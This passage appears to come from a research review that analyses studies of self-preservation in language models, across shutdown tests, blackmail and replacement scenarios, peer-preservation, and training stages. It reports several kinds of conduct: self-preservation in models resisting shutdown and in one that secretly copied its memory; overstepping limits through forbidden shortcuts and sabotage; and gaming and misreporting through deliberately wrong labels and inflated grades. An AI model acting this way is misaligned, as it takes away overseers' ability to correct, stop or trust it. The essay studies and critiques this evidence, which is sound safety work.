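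Models may favor a fine-tuned version of an existing system because it should be easier to install than an unfamiliar product, a reason that would also lead a neutral consultant to recommend it. To distinguish this from self-favoring, researchers could describe a successor from an unrelated developer as equally easy to install.

### Playing a part

The main doubt about the benchmark is that it may measure role-play. None of the models was the deployed system, and some prompts encouraged them to defend it. One told the model to speak as the system described, and another asked whether the company should "fight to retain" the system. In one reasoning trace, a model wrote that the new system looked better on all four tests, then planned to bring up stability and integration costs "to argue for retention".

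Changing the models' instructions changed their advice, as expected if they were acting as advocates. Telling Qwen3-30B Instruct to put the company's interests above its own lowered the rate from 76.6% to 48.3%, and telling it to accept replacement by a superior model lowered the rate to 32.1%. The second instruction lowered Qwen3-30B Thinking's rate from 33.2% to 3.2%.

Migliarini and colleagues treat the remaining 32.1% as evidence that self-preservation competes with explicit instructions. That may be too strong, because a model that follows instructions imperfectly would show some inconsistency anyway, and one sentence removed more than half of the effect.

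The neutral role helps show where the distortion comes from. When the gap was small, gpt-oss-20b in the neutral role mostly sided with the deployed system, so the candidate was the outlier. When the gap was larger, the neutral model sided with the candidate.

Across all gaps, the model's neutral answer matched its answer as the candidate about 81% of the time and its answer as the deployed system about 51% of the time. When the answers from those two roles differ, the neutral answer must match exactly one of them. Together with the outcome rates, these figures imply that the neutral judge sided with the candidate in roughly three-quarters of the reversals. So most of this model's measured bias comes from reluctance to be replaced when it is the deployed system, and about a quarter comes from overselling itself when it is the candidate, which isn't self-preservation.

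The benchmark therefore shows that an assigned role can bias a model's advice about replacement. This resembles the identity experiments, where a model favored whatever name the prompt gave it. Researchers have used agents to test the separate question of whether a model would act to stay in operation.

### Refusing to stop before the task is done

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave agents a series of math problems. Partway through, the agents received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so it could continue. It sometimes did so even when it had been warned about the shutdown in its instructions and told to comply.

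Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined the same environment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) and reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown because it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When the team told the models that complying with the shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini, o3 and the smaller o4-mini all stopped resisting.

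The researchers also removed the conflict between finishing the task and shutting down by asking the models to shut down only after they finished. The models then complied every time, as we would expect if they had resisted only to finish the task. An agent that wanted to survive for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist.

Gemini's reasoning also showed that it often took the warning for part of a puzzle. The math was trivial, and the warning was sudden and dramatic. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compare the test to an escape room in which a voice announces that the game will end early if the player takes the key. Most players would assume the real challenge was to get the key anyway.

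The Palisade researchers replied that the two teams largely agree. They also thought the resistance came mostly from a drive to complete the task, and said they had never claimed to find a survival drive. They disputed one result, because the instruction giving shutdown priority had not eliminated resistance in every model they tested. They added that resistance had appeared in about the second setup they tried. Researchers can produce almost any behavior by searching through enough prompts, but a failure that takes little searching to find is more likely to occur by accident.

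People still disagree about how worrying a task-driven refusal is. One commenter on the post argued that it is exactly what instrumental convergence predicts, because each new task would give an agent a fresh reason to avoid shutdown, even without a lasting survival goal. The commenter expected this reasoning to become stronger as developers train agents on longer tasks.

A co-author of the post distinguished between a goal that a model takes from its instructions and one that it carries from one conversation to the next. If the goal comes from the instructions, developers can add a rule that shutdown always overrides it, but a model with a persistent goal might ignore that rule. The commenter replied that developers can't list every harmful means in advance, so an agent told not to resist shutdown might still do something harmful that nobody had thought to forbid.

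The experiment can't settle this, because it shows only that a clear instruction worked in one environment. Rajamanoharan and Nanda themselves call such instructions a sticking plaster. Another commenter proposed a more informative test, in which shutdown would conflict with a drive created by fine-tuning rather than with a task in the prompt. The reply was that resistance would probably be stronger in that case.

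### Threats of replacement

One version of Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment experiments came closer to isolating self-preservation. An AI agent at a fictional company learned that it was about to be replaced and that an executive involved in the decision was having an affair. Most models blackmailed the executive, even though they had no explicit goal and the replacement would have had the same priorities.

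An unfinished task doesn't explain this result as easily as it explains the Palisade result. But a passage of Anthropic's report, quoted under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, describes several kinds of reasoning. Some models argued that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Some doubted that the replacement had the same priorities. Others immediately claimed that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic couldn't determine how much of the behavior came from a desire to survive, from poor reasoning about the company's interests, or from suspicion of the setup. The scenario also has a secret, a threat and a deadline, like a thriller, so a model might produce blackmail because such stories usually continue that way.

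In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report that Claude models have since improved substantially on the original blackmail tests. They also used simulated workplaces to look for new failures in newer models from six companies.

In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to comply gracefully if its operator ordered a shutdown. After the order came, the agent first published a backup of its memory. When the operator asked it to take the backup down, it removed the visible request for help but made a secret copy. In its reasoning, it wrote that it would be "proactive about my own continuity". This is one of the clearest examples of self-preservation in any test, because keeping the copy did nothing for the tasks the operator had set. But it is a single case, and the researchers were looking for failures in this model and chose it because it was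 striking. It shows that the behavior is possible, but not how common it is.

### Protecting values from retraining

A model can also try to preserve its values by interfering with training. Lynch and colleagues tested this by asking models to label transcripts "compliant" or "noncompliant", depending on whether the model in the transcript had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused a request on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was always "noncompliant".

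The standard and reversed versions used the same transcripts. In the standard version, the judge read in its prompt that developers would use transcripts labeled "noncompliant" to discourage such behavior in future models, so an honest label would help remove the refusals. In the reversed version, developers would instead discourage the behavior in transcripts labeled "compliant", so an honest label would help protect the refusals.

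| Judge | Wrong labels when honesty threatens the refusals | Wrong labels when honesty protects them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

Only the stated consequence changed, so the judges can't simply have misread the transcripts. A stricter definition of compliance removed much of the problem. Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 6.7%, mainly because it gave no valid label 75.6% of the time. Most such responses from the Claude judges were deliberate refusals. Opus 4.8 gave the correct label in 92.2% of cases under this definition.

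Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time when it had the original, looser definition and an explicit option to abstain. Those cases are harder to excuse because the judge could have objected openly without penalty.

It is less clear that the judges were protecting themselves. In some of its reasoning, Opus 4.8 objected to "training future versions of me", which sounds like resistance to its own modification. Elsewhere it objected to making any AI more willing to help with surveillance. The experiment can't separate these motives because every prompt placed the judge in its own developer's training pipeline. A further test could have a Claude judge label transcripts for training another company's model. If it mislabeled them just as often, its concern would be with the behavior rather than itself.

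Judges from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels in the standard version, at 11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This doesn't show that they are more trustworthy in general, because the researchers had selected transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to regard as morally important. Other judges might have given more wrong labels on a different selection.

### Shortcuts in ordinary work

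Dramatic scenarios make it hard to estimate how agents behave in ordinary situations. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses seven tasks that resemble routine computer work, such as keeping a cloud service within budget or continuing a software rollout during maintenance. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut that nothing in the prompt points to. In most versions, company policy forbids the shortcut.

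Ten models each completed 168 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none, but 168 runs each can't rule out a true rate of up to about 2%.

The researchers changed the conditions while keeping the tasks the same. The counts below follow from the total and the differences they report.

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
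|---|---|
| Policy forbids the shortcut and the official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical and existential stakes | 3 |
| Policy is vague about the shortcut | 14 |
| Policy permits the shortcut | 17 |
| Policy permits the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 |
| Policy forbids the shortcut, but the official procedure is blocked | 37 |

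When policy forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked, agents took the shortcut in only 17 of 840 runs (2%). They took it far more often when it was the only way to finish, but raising the stakes had no such effect. This supports a task-based explanation, since the agents responded to whether the shortcut was useful rather than to how desperate the situation sounded.

The agents' actions fit this explanation too. A review confirmed that in 83 of the 86 cases the agent deliberately used a shortcut for the task, and in 74 of these it had tried the official procedure first. In one blocked budget task, the model GLM-5.1 took credits from another team and wrote that the finance department could sort it out later. At the same point, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

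The 5.1% isn't a self-preservation rate, however. Most of the tasks concern money, computing quotas or access. Even the tasks about termination involve ending a training run or a virtual machine, and an agent may protect a training run without any interest in its own survival. The seven tasks are better evidence of how agents treat obstacles, and they don't show whether an agent would treat its own shutdown as one.

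Clear rules helped here, as they did in the shutdown experiment. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated three of the blocked tasks with the two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking policy reduced this to 4 of 18. Giving the agent an official way to report that it was stuck, and counting such a report as success, had the same effect. The samples are small, and some agents still broke the rule. One of them filed the report only after it had taken the shortcut.

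### Protecting another model

Agents sometimes take similar steps to protect another AI system, when their own survival isn't at stake. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which Fortune (2026) described in April as a working paper from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, Potter and colleagues gave seven models tasks that would lead to the shutdown of another AI agent. All seven models sometimes acted to protect it.

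In a typical scenario, a model grades another agent's work, which is bad enough to deserve a low grade, and a low grade triggers that agent's shutdown. Some models inflated the grade. In related scenarios, some disabled the shutdown or moved the other agent's weights to a safe place. Dawn Song, who led the research, said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt never mentioned preservation. The models learned about their relationship with the other agent from documents they found during the task.

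An independent replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, found the same pattern in five models, which protected the other agent more when it had a better record as a colleague. The documents summarized this record as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Protection rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original results, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points.

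In the replication's most informative test, the researchers replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept the working relationship the same. Across four models, misconduct rates didn't differ significantly between the AI and human versions. With about 50 runs per condition, the test could have missed a modest difference, but it showed no sign of strong loyalty to other AI systems.

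If models counted all AI systems as part of their "self", they should protect an AI colleague more than a human one. This result fits better with a general reluctance to harm colleagues, particularly good ones. Models could have learned that reluctance from human writing about loyalty and unfair dismissal, or from training that rewards kindness.

Protecting other models would still undermine oversight if developers used one model to evaluate another. Models don't always hide it, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 often refused the task openly, arguing that shutting down the other agent was unethical. When Kimi K2.5 protected another agent, it almost always acknowledged in its reasoning that this conflicted with its instructions and explained why it did so anyway.

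More reasoning reduced peer-preservation in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 but increased it in Gemini 3 Flash. In the role-swap test, more reasoning reduced bias in every model tested with different amounts of it. This difference is another reason not to attribute the two behaviors to a single drive.

In one of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as a research agent and tried to protect another model. It objected to an experiment that it thought would take away the model's ability to say it no longer consented to training. After the project lead overruled it, Gemini interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11 of them. The other 11 models interfered secretly in only one of their 220 runs, but many interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, placed holds or made unauthorized changes in 13 of its 20 runs.

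The presence of another agent may change how a model treats its own shutdown. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang had four models make decisions about their own shutdown, with and without information about a peer. With that information, GPT-4o's self-preservation rate rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 2% to 83%.

A stable wish to survive would not depend so heavily on whether the model is told about a peer. Information about a peer may make a routine administrative decision look like a moral dilemma, or make the prompt read more like a story. Yang doesn't claim that self-preservation develops into peer-preservation within a model. The two behaviors may instead share a cause, such as a tendency to treat shutdown as harm.

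### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better or worse than it would at work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's original scenario. Lynch and colleagues report that it did so about 7% of the time when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. The absence of blackmail in the original scenario therefore depended partly on the model recognizing the test.

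In Palisade's environment, suspicion of being tested seems to have had the opposite effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reasoned that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle, so believing it was in a test encouraged it to resist. Suppressing that belief might have made it more obedient.

A model's writing about being tested doesn't reliably show whether the test affected its behavior. In the simulated research project, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. A model can also recognize a test without writing about it.

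Migliarini and colleagues used the role-swap test to check whether models hide their bias when they know they are being tested. If they do, suppressing that knowledge should raise the self-preservation rate. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, suppressing it only changed the rate from 56.7% to 56.2%, while strengthening the model's representation of being tested lowered the rate to 39.9%. This shows that awareness of a test can mask the bias, but that it had little effect in this model, which had voiced suspicion of being tested in fewer than 1% of its outputs.

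Claude Haiku 4.5's results are harder to interpret. Its self-preservation rate was only about 13%, and 42.6% of its outputs contained phrases such as "conflict of interest" or "self-preservation". It may have identified the conflict and corrected for it, as a fair adviser should, or it may have identified what the benchmark measures. The researchers couldn't use steering to test these explanations because they didn't have access to the model's activations.

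The same uncertainty applies to the low rates in ordinary office tasks. Reviewers found clear statements about being tested in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, which suggests that the tasks were fairly convincing. But Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 might have avoided every shortcut for the same reason that Sonnet 4.5 avoided blackmail. Their developers could check by rerunning the tasks with test awareness suppressed.

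## Which stages of training raise or lower self-preservation

Researchers need models that differ in only one stage of training, or checkpoints from a single training run, to learn which stage makes a model resist shutdown or replacement. Experiments so far show that text about AI in pretraining affects how often a model chooses self-serving actions, and that supervised fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken self-preservation. They show much less about reinforcement learning. Most of the experiments also count resisting shutdown together with other kinds of misbehavior.

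### Copying people and fictional machines

Pretraining data includes a great deal of writing by people who want to stay alive, and many stories in which an AI fights being switched off. A pretrained model may resist shutdown because such text usually continues that way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main explanation for why Claude 4 models committed blackmail in Anthropic's tests. At the time, Anthropic's safety training consisted mostly of chats in which the model had no tools, so it didn't cover an agent with access to a company's email. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would.

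In a test where the agent could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the prompt called the agent Claude than when it used another name, as this explanation predicts. Safety training seems to have taught the model to behave well as the character Claude more than as an AI agent in general.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such text directly. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI and of menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, replacing about 9% of the pretraining data. For two others, they added synthetic articles, stories and lecture transcripts, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

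The models then answered 4,174 questions that each described a situation and offered two actions. The bad action, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, would help an AI pursue almost any goal. In one question, the model designs its successor, and the bad action is to make the successor secretly loyal to the model's values. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but none for the other 1,503.

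| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

The second column is the better test, because the added documents had not covered those situations. Stories of good behavior still helped there, and those of bad behavior had no effect. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% may partly reflect confusion. Guessing can't explain the fall to 22% after filtering. But a model that has read little about AI may not see why an AI would want to avoid shutdown, which is different from not minding shutdown.

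Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same SFT and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on unfiltered text made bad choices 34% of the time, and the one trained on extra stories about well-behaved AI did so 9% of the time. The model trained on extra stories about treacherous AI also did better than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target.

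The good stories also worked when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of base-model training, so developers could try this on an existing base model. After SFT and DPO, the resulting model made bad choices 15.2% of the time without a special prompt, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on the stories throughout. But the experiment didn't include reinforcement learning, and the models were too small to test as agents.

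### The human half of the explanation

Tice and colleagues varied what the models read about AI, so their work leaves open how much self-preservation comes from what people write about their own lives. Fine-tuning experiments give a hint. In *Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua and colleagues trained models to claim that they were conscious. The models also expressed sadness about being shut down and a wish for lasting memory and more autonomy. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reports that none of these attitudes appeared explicitly in the training text. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

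Almost everyone who writes about being conscious is a person, and most people don't want to die, so a model that learns to claim consciousness may also pick up that preference and other human ones. But prompting GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious shifted its stated preferences in generally the same directions as the fine-tuning did, and more strongly. The fine-tuned models may therefore have been playing a role learned in pretraining. They also remained cooperative on practical tasks, so the sadness they express may not affect what they do.

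### Teaching a model reasons to continue

Supervised fine-tuning can install self-preservation on purpose. In July 2026, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B to treat its continued operation as worth preserving. They used three versions of the training answers:

- In the one-shot version, a teacher model answered each question after reading a description of the trait.
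- In the rewrite version, the teacher revised those answers to make the reasons for the trait more explicit. For example, asked whether it is alive, the model says that it isn't alive biologically, then explains that shutting it down would lose what it has learned about its users and the work it hasn't finished.
- The stripped version started from the rewrite and removed the model's personal stake, but kept the recommendation to continue.

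The researchers then put the models through 36 simulated situations, such as a shutdown or a move to a new system. Another model played the user for up to eight turns, and a judge scored the conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. The rewrite version produced the strongest self-preservation. In one conversation, the model worked at a university help desk during an account migration, and the user repeatedly asked for a short incident note. The model kept recommending that the university keep it available, citing its troubleshooting experience. The judge gave this an 8 because the model argued for itself but did not refuse the work or lie.

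This shows that personal reasons for continuing can strengthen the trait on questions outside the training set. It doesn't show how much weaker the trait would be without any reasons, because the answers stripped of personal reasons still included the argument that shutting the model down would disrupt operations. The content of the reasons may also matter less than it seems. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained a model to put its final answers to math problems in a box, then tested it on other kinds of question. It boxed 10.3% of those answers after training on examples alone and 94.5% when the examples also stated the rule. When the examples began with an irrelevant sentence instead of the rule, it boxed 62.5%.

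Training Qwen on reasons written by the teacher, GPT-4.1, produced a stronger trait than training it on reasons it wrote itself, but also lowered its score on a graduate-level science test more. Fine-tuning a model on another model's explanations could therefore change both its attitude to shutdown and its ability.

### Shutdown resistance as a side effect

Developers can also cause shutdown resistance by accident, because some training data has effects that nobody would guess from reading it. For example, one dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it more dishonest. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for more such cases. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on each dataset of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers, then checked whether it showed one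 of eight target behaviors, including resisting shutdown. They found 6,575 datasets that raised the target behavior above its usual rate, and 72% of these also raised it in all five other models tested.

In November 2026 they reported that 25 machine learning researchers had tried to predict the side effects of 64 of these datasets. The participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most common side effect was greater resistance to shutdown, which occurred with 67% of the datasets, although the search had often not targeted it.

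Ye and colleagues offer an explanation for the increases that doesn't assume fine-tuning gives a model a will to live. The original model often answered questions about its shutdown with a disclaimer or a stock refusal. Fine-tuning made it more willing to engage with these questions, which allowed it to argue for staying on. The 67% doesn't apply to ordinary training data, because the researchers had selected the datasets for having side effects. The increases were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training.

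A rise in resistance after any training stage could come from a change in how often the model answers with a disclaimer. To rule this out, researchers should report how often each checkpoint gives a disclaimer and compare resistance among the answers without one.

### Teaching a model to accept shutdown

According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic first tried to remove the behavior it had found in Claude 4 by training on scenarios similar to those in the test. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an agent could reach its goal by unethical means, such as sabotaging a competing AI or preventing its own shutdown. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved well and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misbehavior on three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

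Training on better reasons worked much better than training on the right action alone. The researchers added instructions that led the model to discuss its values in the training transcripts, then removed the instructions before training. This lowered the rate to about 3%. They then tried a dataset in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice lowered the rate to roughly 1%, about the same as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The most important step in making the advice was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

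The model's reasoning also changed. Before this training, it might argue that it had to prevent its decommissioning because it could not serve its goal once decommissioned, which is the logic of instrumental convergence. After the training, it considered blackmail, rejected it, and concluded that the company's decision was legitimate. In one transcript it wrote that an AI willing to blackmail its operators was "exactly the kind of AI that should be shut down".

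The researchers also tried to change what the model had learned in pretraining. They trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then gave it ordinary chat training. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Together with the pretraining experiment, this is good evidence that stories about AI influence this kind of behavior. It is weaker evidence that bad stories caused the original blackmail, because good stories could reduce blackmail even if something else had caused it.

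The Next Web (2026) reported in May that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on this test. The zeros for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are less meaningful than they seem because Anthropic had trained those two models on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those in its training. Anthropic didn't train the later models on such scenarios, so their scores are better evidence of whether the training generalized, though a model can still score lower because it recognizes the test.

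Later fine-tuning can weaken the effect of this kind of training. De la Fuente and Conmy studied a version of Qwen3-32B trained to answer according to a philosophy of impermanence, which should make a model less attached to its own continuation. They measured how often it let someone die or copied itself out of its system in fictional scenarios. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on ordinary instructions eroded its good behavior, but mixing those instructions in from the start preserved it.

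### Preference training and questionnaires

The best-known early claim about training and self-preservation comes from Perez and colleagues (2022), who asked language models many questions about their preferences. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) reports that the models with more RLHF training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. Larger models also expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals.

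The early result is best read as evidence that RLHF changed how those models answered questions about shutdown. A questionnaire records a model's statements about itself, and preference training directly shapes those statements. It can teach a model to deny any wish to survive, but it could also make the model more likely to express one, by teaching it to answer as a character with opinions. The order of the options can also affect the answers.

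More recent evidence doesn't show that preference training consistently raises or lowers self-preservation. The models that Tice and colleagues pretrained on unfiltered text made fewer bad choices after SFT and DPO. In Olmo 3, an openly released model family, a related rate was higher after DPO than after SFT. The two DPO recipes are similar, but the results don't necessarily conflict. Tice and colleagues measured the combined effect of both stages, so a large fall during SFT could have hidden a smaller rise during DPO.

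### Reinforcement learning across sixteen checkpoints

He et al. (2025) built a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to test whether models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. They compared different models, which usually also differ in size, data and safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

In October 2026, Alparslan and colleagues used the same benchmark on checkpoints of one model, Olmo 3 7B Think. Its developers trained it with SFT on long examples of reasoning, then DPO, then RLVR on math, coding and other tasks with checkable answers (*Olmo 3*, 2025). The model answered the same 76 prompts at each checkpoint, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for instrumental behavior. The instrumental rate is the share of answers that scored at least 0.5. The table shows most of the 16 checkpoints.

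| Checkpoint | Answers flagged, of 76 | Instrumental rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 19 | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After DPO | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| RLVR step 50 | 29 | 38.2% | 28–50% |
| Step 100 | 28 | 36.8% | 26–49% |
| Step 175 | 26 | 34.2% | 24–45% |
| Step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Step 275 | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Step 450 | 27 | 35.5% | 25–46% |
| Step 600 | 24 | 31.6% | 22–43% |
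| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% | 9–25% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that the rate rose during DPO and early reinforcement learning, then fell below its starting point. The later fall is much better supported than the early rise. The peak at step 200 is a single checkpoint, with nine more flagged answers than the checkpoint before it and six more than the one after. The rate averaged 38.0% over the nine checkpoints from step 50 to step 450, almost the same as after DPO. These figures are therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning raised the rate at any point.

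Even the rise during DPO is uncertain. Between SFT and DPO, 18 answers became instrumental and 8 stopped being instrumental. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. Between SFT and the final model, 3 answers became instrumental and 13 stopped. Under the same assumption, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

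The study's abstract and main text report different p-values for the overall fall. The abstract gives 0.015 for a t-test and 0.03 for a Wilcoxon test, which doesn't assume a bell curve. The main text gives 0.009 and 0.02. All four are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the tests were one-sided, meaning that they looked only for a decrease. A two-sided test is more suitable when theory predicts an increase. It would roughly double these values, which would put the larger Wilcoxon figure at about 0.06, above the threshold.

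The rate for the larger Olmo 3 32B Think also fell, from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% at the end of training. That comparison has no checkpoints in between, so the drop could have happened during DPO or reinforcement learning.

### Doubts about the measurement

The rate covers much more than self-preservation, so it could fall by half while shutdown evasion stayed the same. InstrumentalEval's six kinds of task test whether a model evades shutdown, hacks, copies itself, hides unwanted behavior, pretends to be aligned, or deceives. In one task, the model helps organize a climate conference that some influential skeptics plan to attend, and is asked about steps that people might not notice immediately.

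Disagreement between the judges is a more serious problem. At step 200, GPT-4o and a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed on only 55% of the answers. GPT-4o flagged 46% of them, so a judge that flagged answers at random would have agreed with it on 46–54%, depending on how many it flagged. Agreement rose to 88% for the final model, which Alparslan and colleagues take as a sign that its answers were easier to classify.

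A simpler explanation is that Gemini flagged almost nothing. The judges agreed on 75.0% of answers after SFT and 88.2% at the end, exactly the shares that GPT-4o did not flag. The average gap between their scores, 0.303 after SFT and 0.224 at the end, equals GPT-4o's own average score at each stage. Gemini scoring every answer zero would produce both matches. Perhaps GPT-4o flagged harmless answers, Gemini missed harmful ones, or the software failed to read Gemini's scores. In any case, the rising agreement doesn't confirm the trajectory, which depends on GPT-4o alone.

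Alparslan and colleagues also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. A model trained to reason at length may reach that limit before it decides what to do, so the judge would have only unfinished reasoning to score. If the model reasoned for longer as training went on, later checkpoints might have received lower scores because they stopped before stating a plan. The limit could also raise scores if the early part of the reasoning lists bad options that the model would have rejected later. Repeating the test without the limit would show whether it affected the scores.

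The researchers checked whether the wording of the prompts explained the result. They labeled 41 of the 76 prompts as harmful in tone and the rest as neutral. Tone and two other features of the wording accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores, and correcting for tone didn't change the difference between the SFT model and the final model.

### Why the rate might have fallen

The fall, if it is real, could have several causes. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for correct answers gives a model little reason to seek resources or protect itself, and that training may have focused the model on the kinds of reasoning that earn reward. This is plausible because a plan to avoid shutdown adds nothing to the reward for solving a math problem, so such plans could become rarer as other habits become more common.

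They also mention limits on how far the model can drift from its starting point, but that doesn't fit Olmo 3 well. Its reinforcement learning had no drift penalty, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). This corresponds to setting β to zero in the formula for the best policy under RLHF, so that only reward matters.

Anthropic's results add some evidence that the content of reinforcement learning matters. Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behavior to four versions of a small Claude model, each with different earlier training. Misbehavior kept falling in all four, including the one without special preparation, and the better-prepared versions continued to misbehave less. In a separate experiment, misbehavior fell faster when the researchers added descriptions of tools to some of the training tasks, even though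 the tasks didn't require them.

Kutasov and colleagues treat the continued improvement as evidence that reinforcement learning hadn't caused the original blackmail. But this run used only tasks that target harmlessness, so it can't show what happens when agents are rewarded for finishing long coding or office tasks and would lose that reward if interrupted. The team's conclusion that earlier stages matter most has some outside support. De la Fuente and Conmy cite work by Engels and colleagues (2026) that traced many of Gemini's safety-related traits to pretraining and SFT, though that work also covers only one developer's training recipe.

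### Why Qwen's two variants don't settle it

Migliarini and colleagues compared two variants of Qwen3-30B that share a base model. In their role-swap test, the Instruct variant, which answers directly, had a self-preservation rate of 76.6%, and the Thinking variant had a rate of 33.2%. They attribute the difference to reasoning skills from reinforcement learning.

Comparing the two 30B variants doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because they also differ in whether they reason before answering. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights, and software switches reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of the answer. Switching it off raised the rate by 44.0 percentage points, slightly more than the 43.4-point gap between the 30B variants. Switching reasoning on or off can therefore produce a gap this large without any change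 in training. The Thinking variant's rate also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

Qwen's training also makes the comparison harder. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers put only their largest models through all four stages of training and trained the smaller ones to imitate them. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) lists the original Qwen3-30B among the smaller models, which learned both modes through supervised fine-tuning and from a larger model's feedback on their own outputs. A difference between the modes could therefore have come from the larger model.

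Comparing different models can reverse the result. DeepSeek-R1, known for its reinforcement learning on reasoning, had a rate of 49.4%, while the later DeepSeek-V3.2 had 39.9% without reasoning.

### An experiment that could separate the stages

Olmo 3 suits a better test because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) showed that such a study is practical by tracking sycophancy through 85 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from pretraining to the end of post-training. It compared the checkpoints question by question, which can show whether a later model gives sycophantic answers to the same questions as an earlier one or has developed a different pattern with a similar average.

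To measure self-preservation, researchers could give the role-swap test to every checkpoint, with a few examples in the prompt to help base models follow the format. The test doesn't require a judge to decide what counts as instrumental. With 1,000 scenarios, the standard error of a rate near 25% would be about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 76 prompts. They should let the model finish reasoning, then repeat the test with reasoning switched off. If two checkpoints differ only with reasoning on, training may have changed how the model reasons but not its first inclination.

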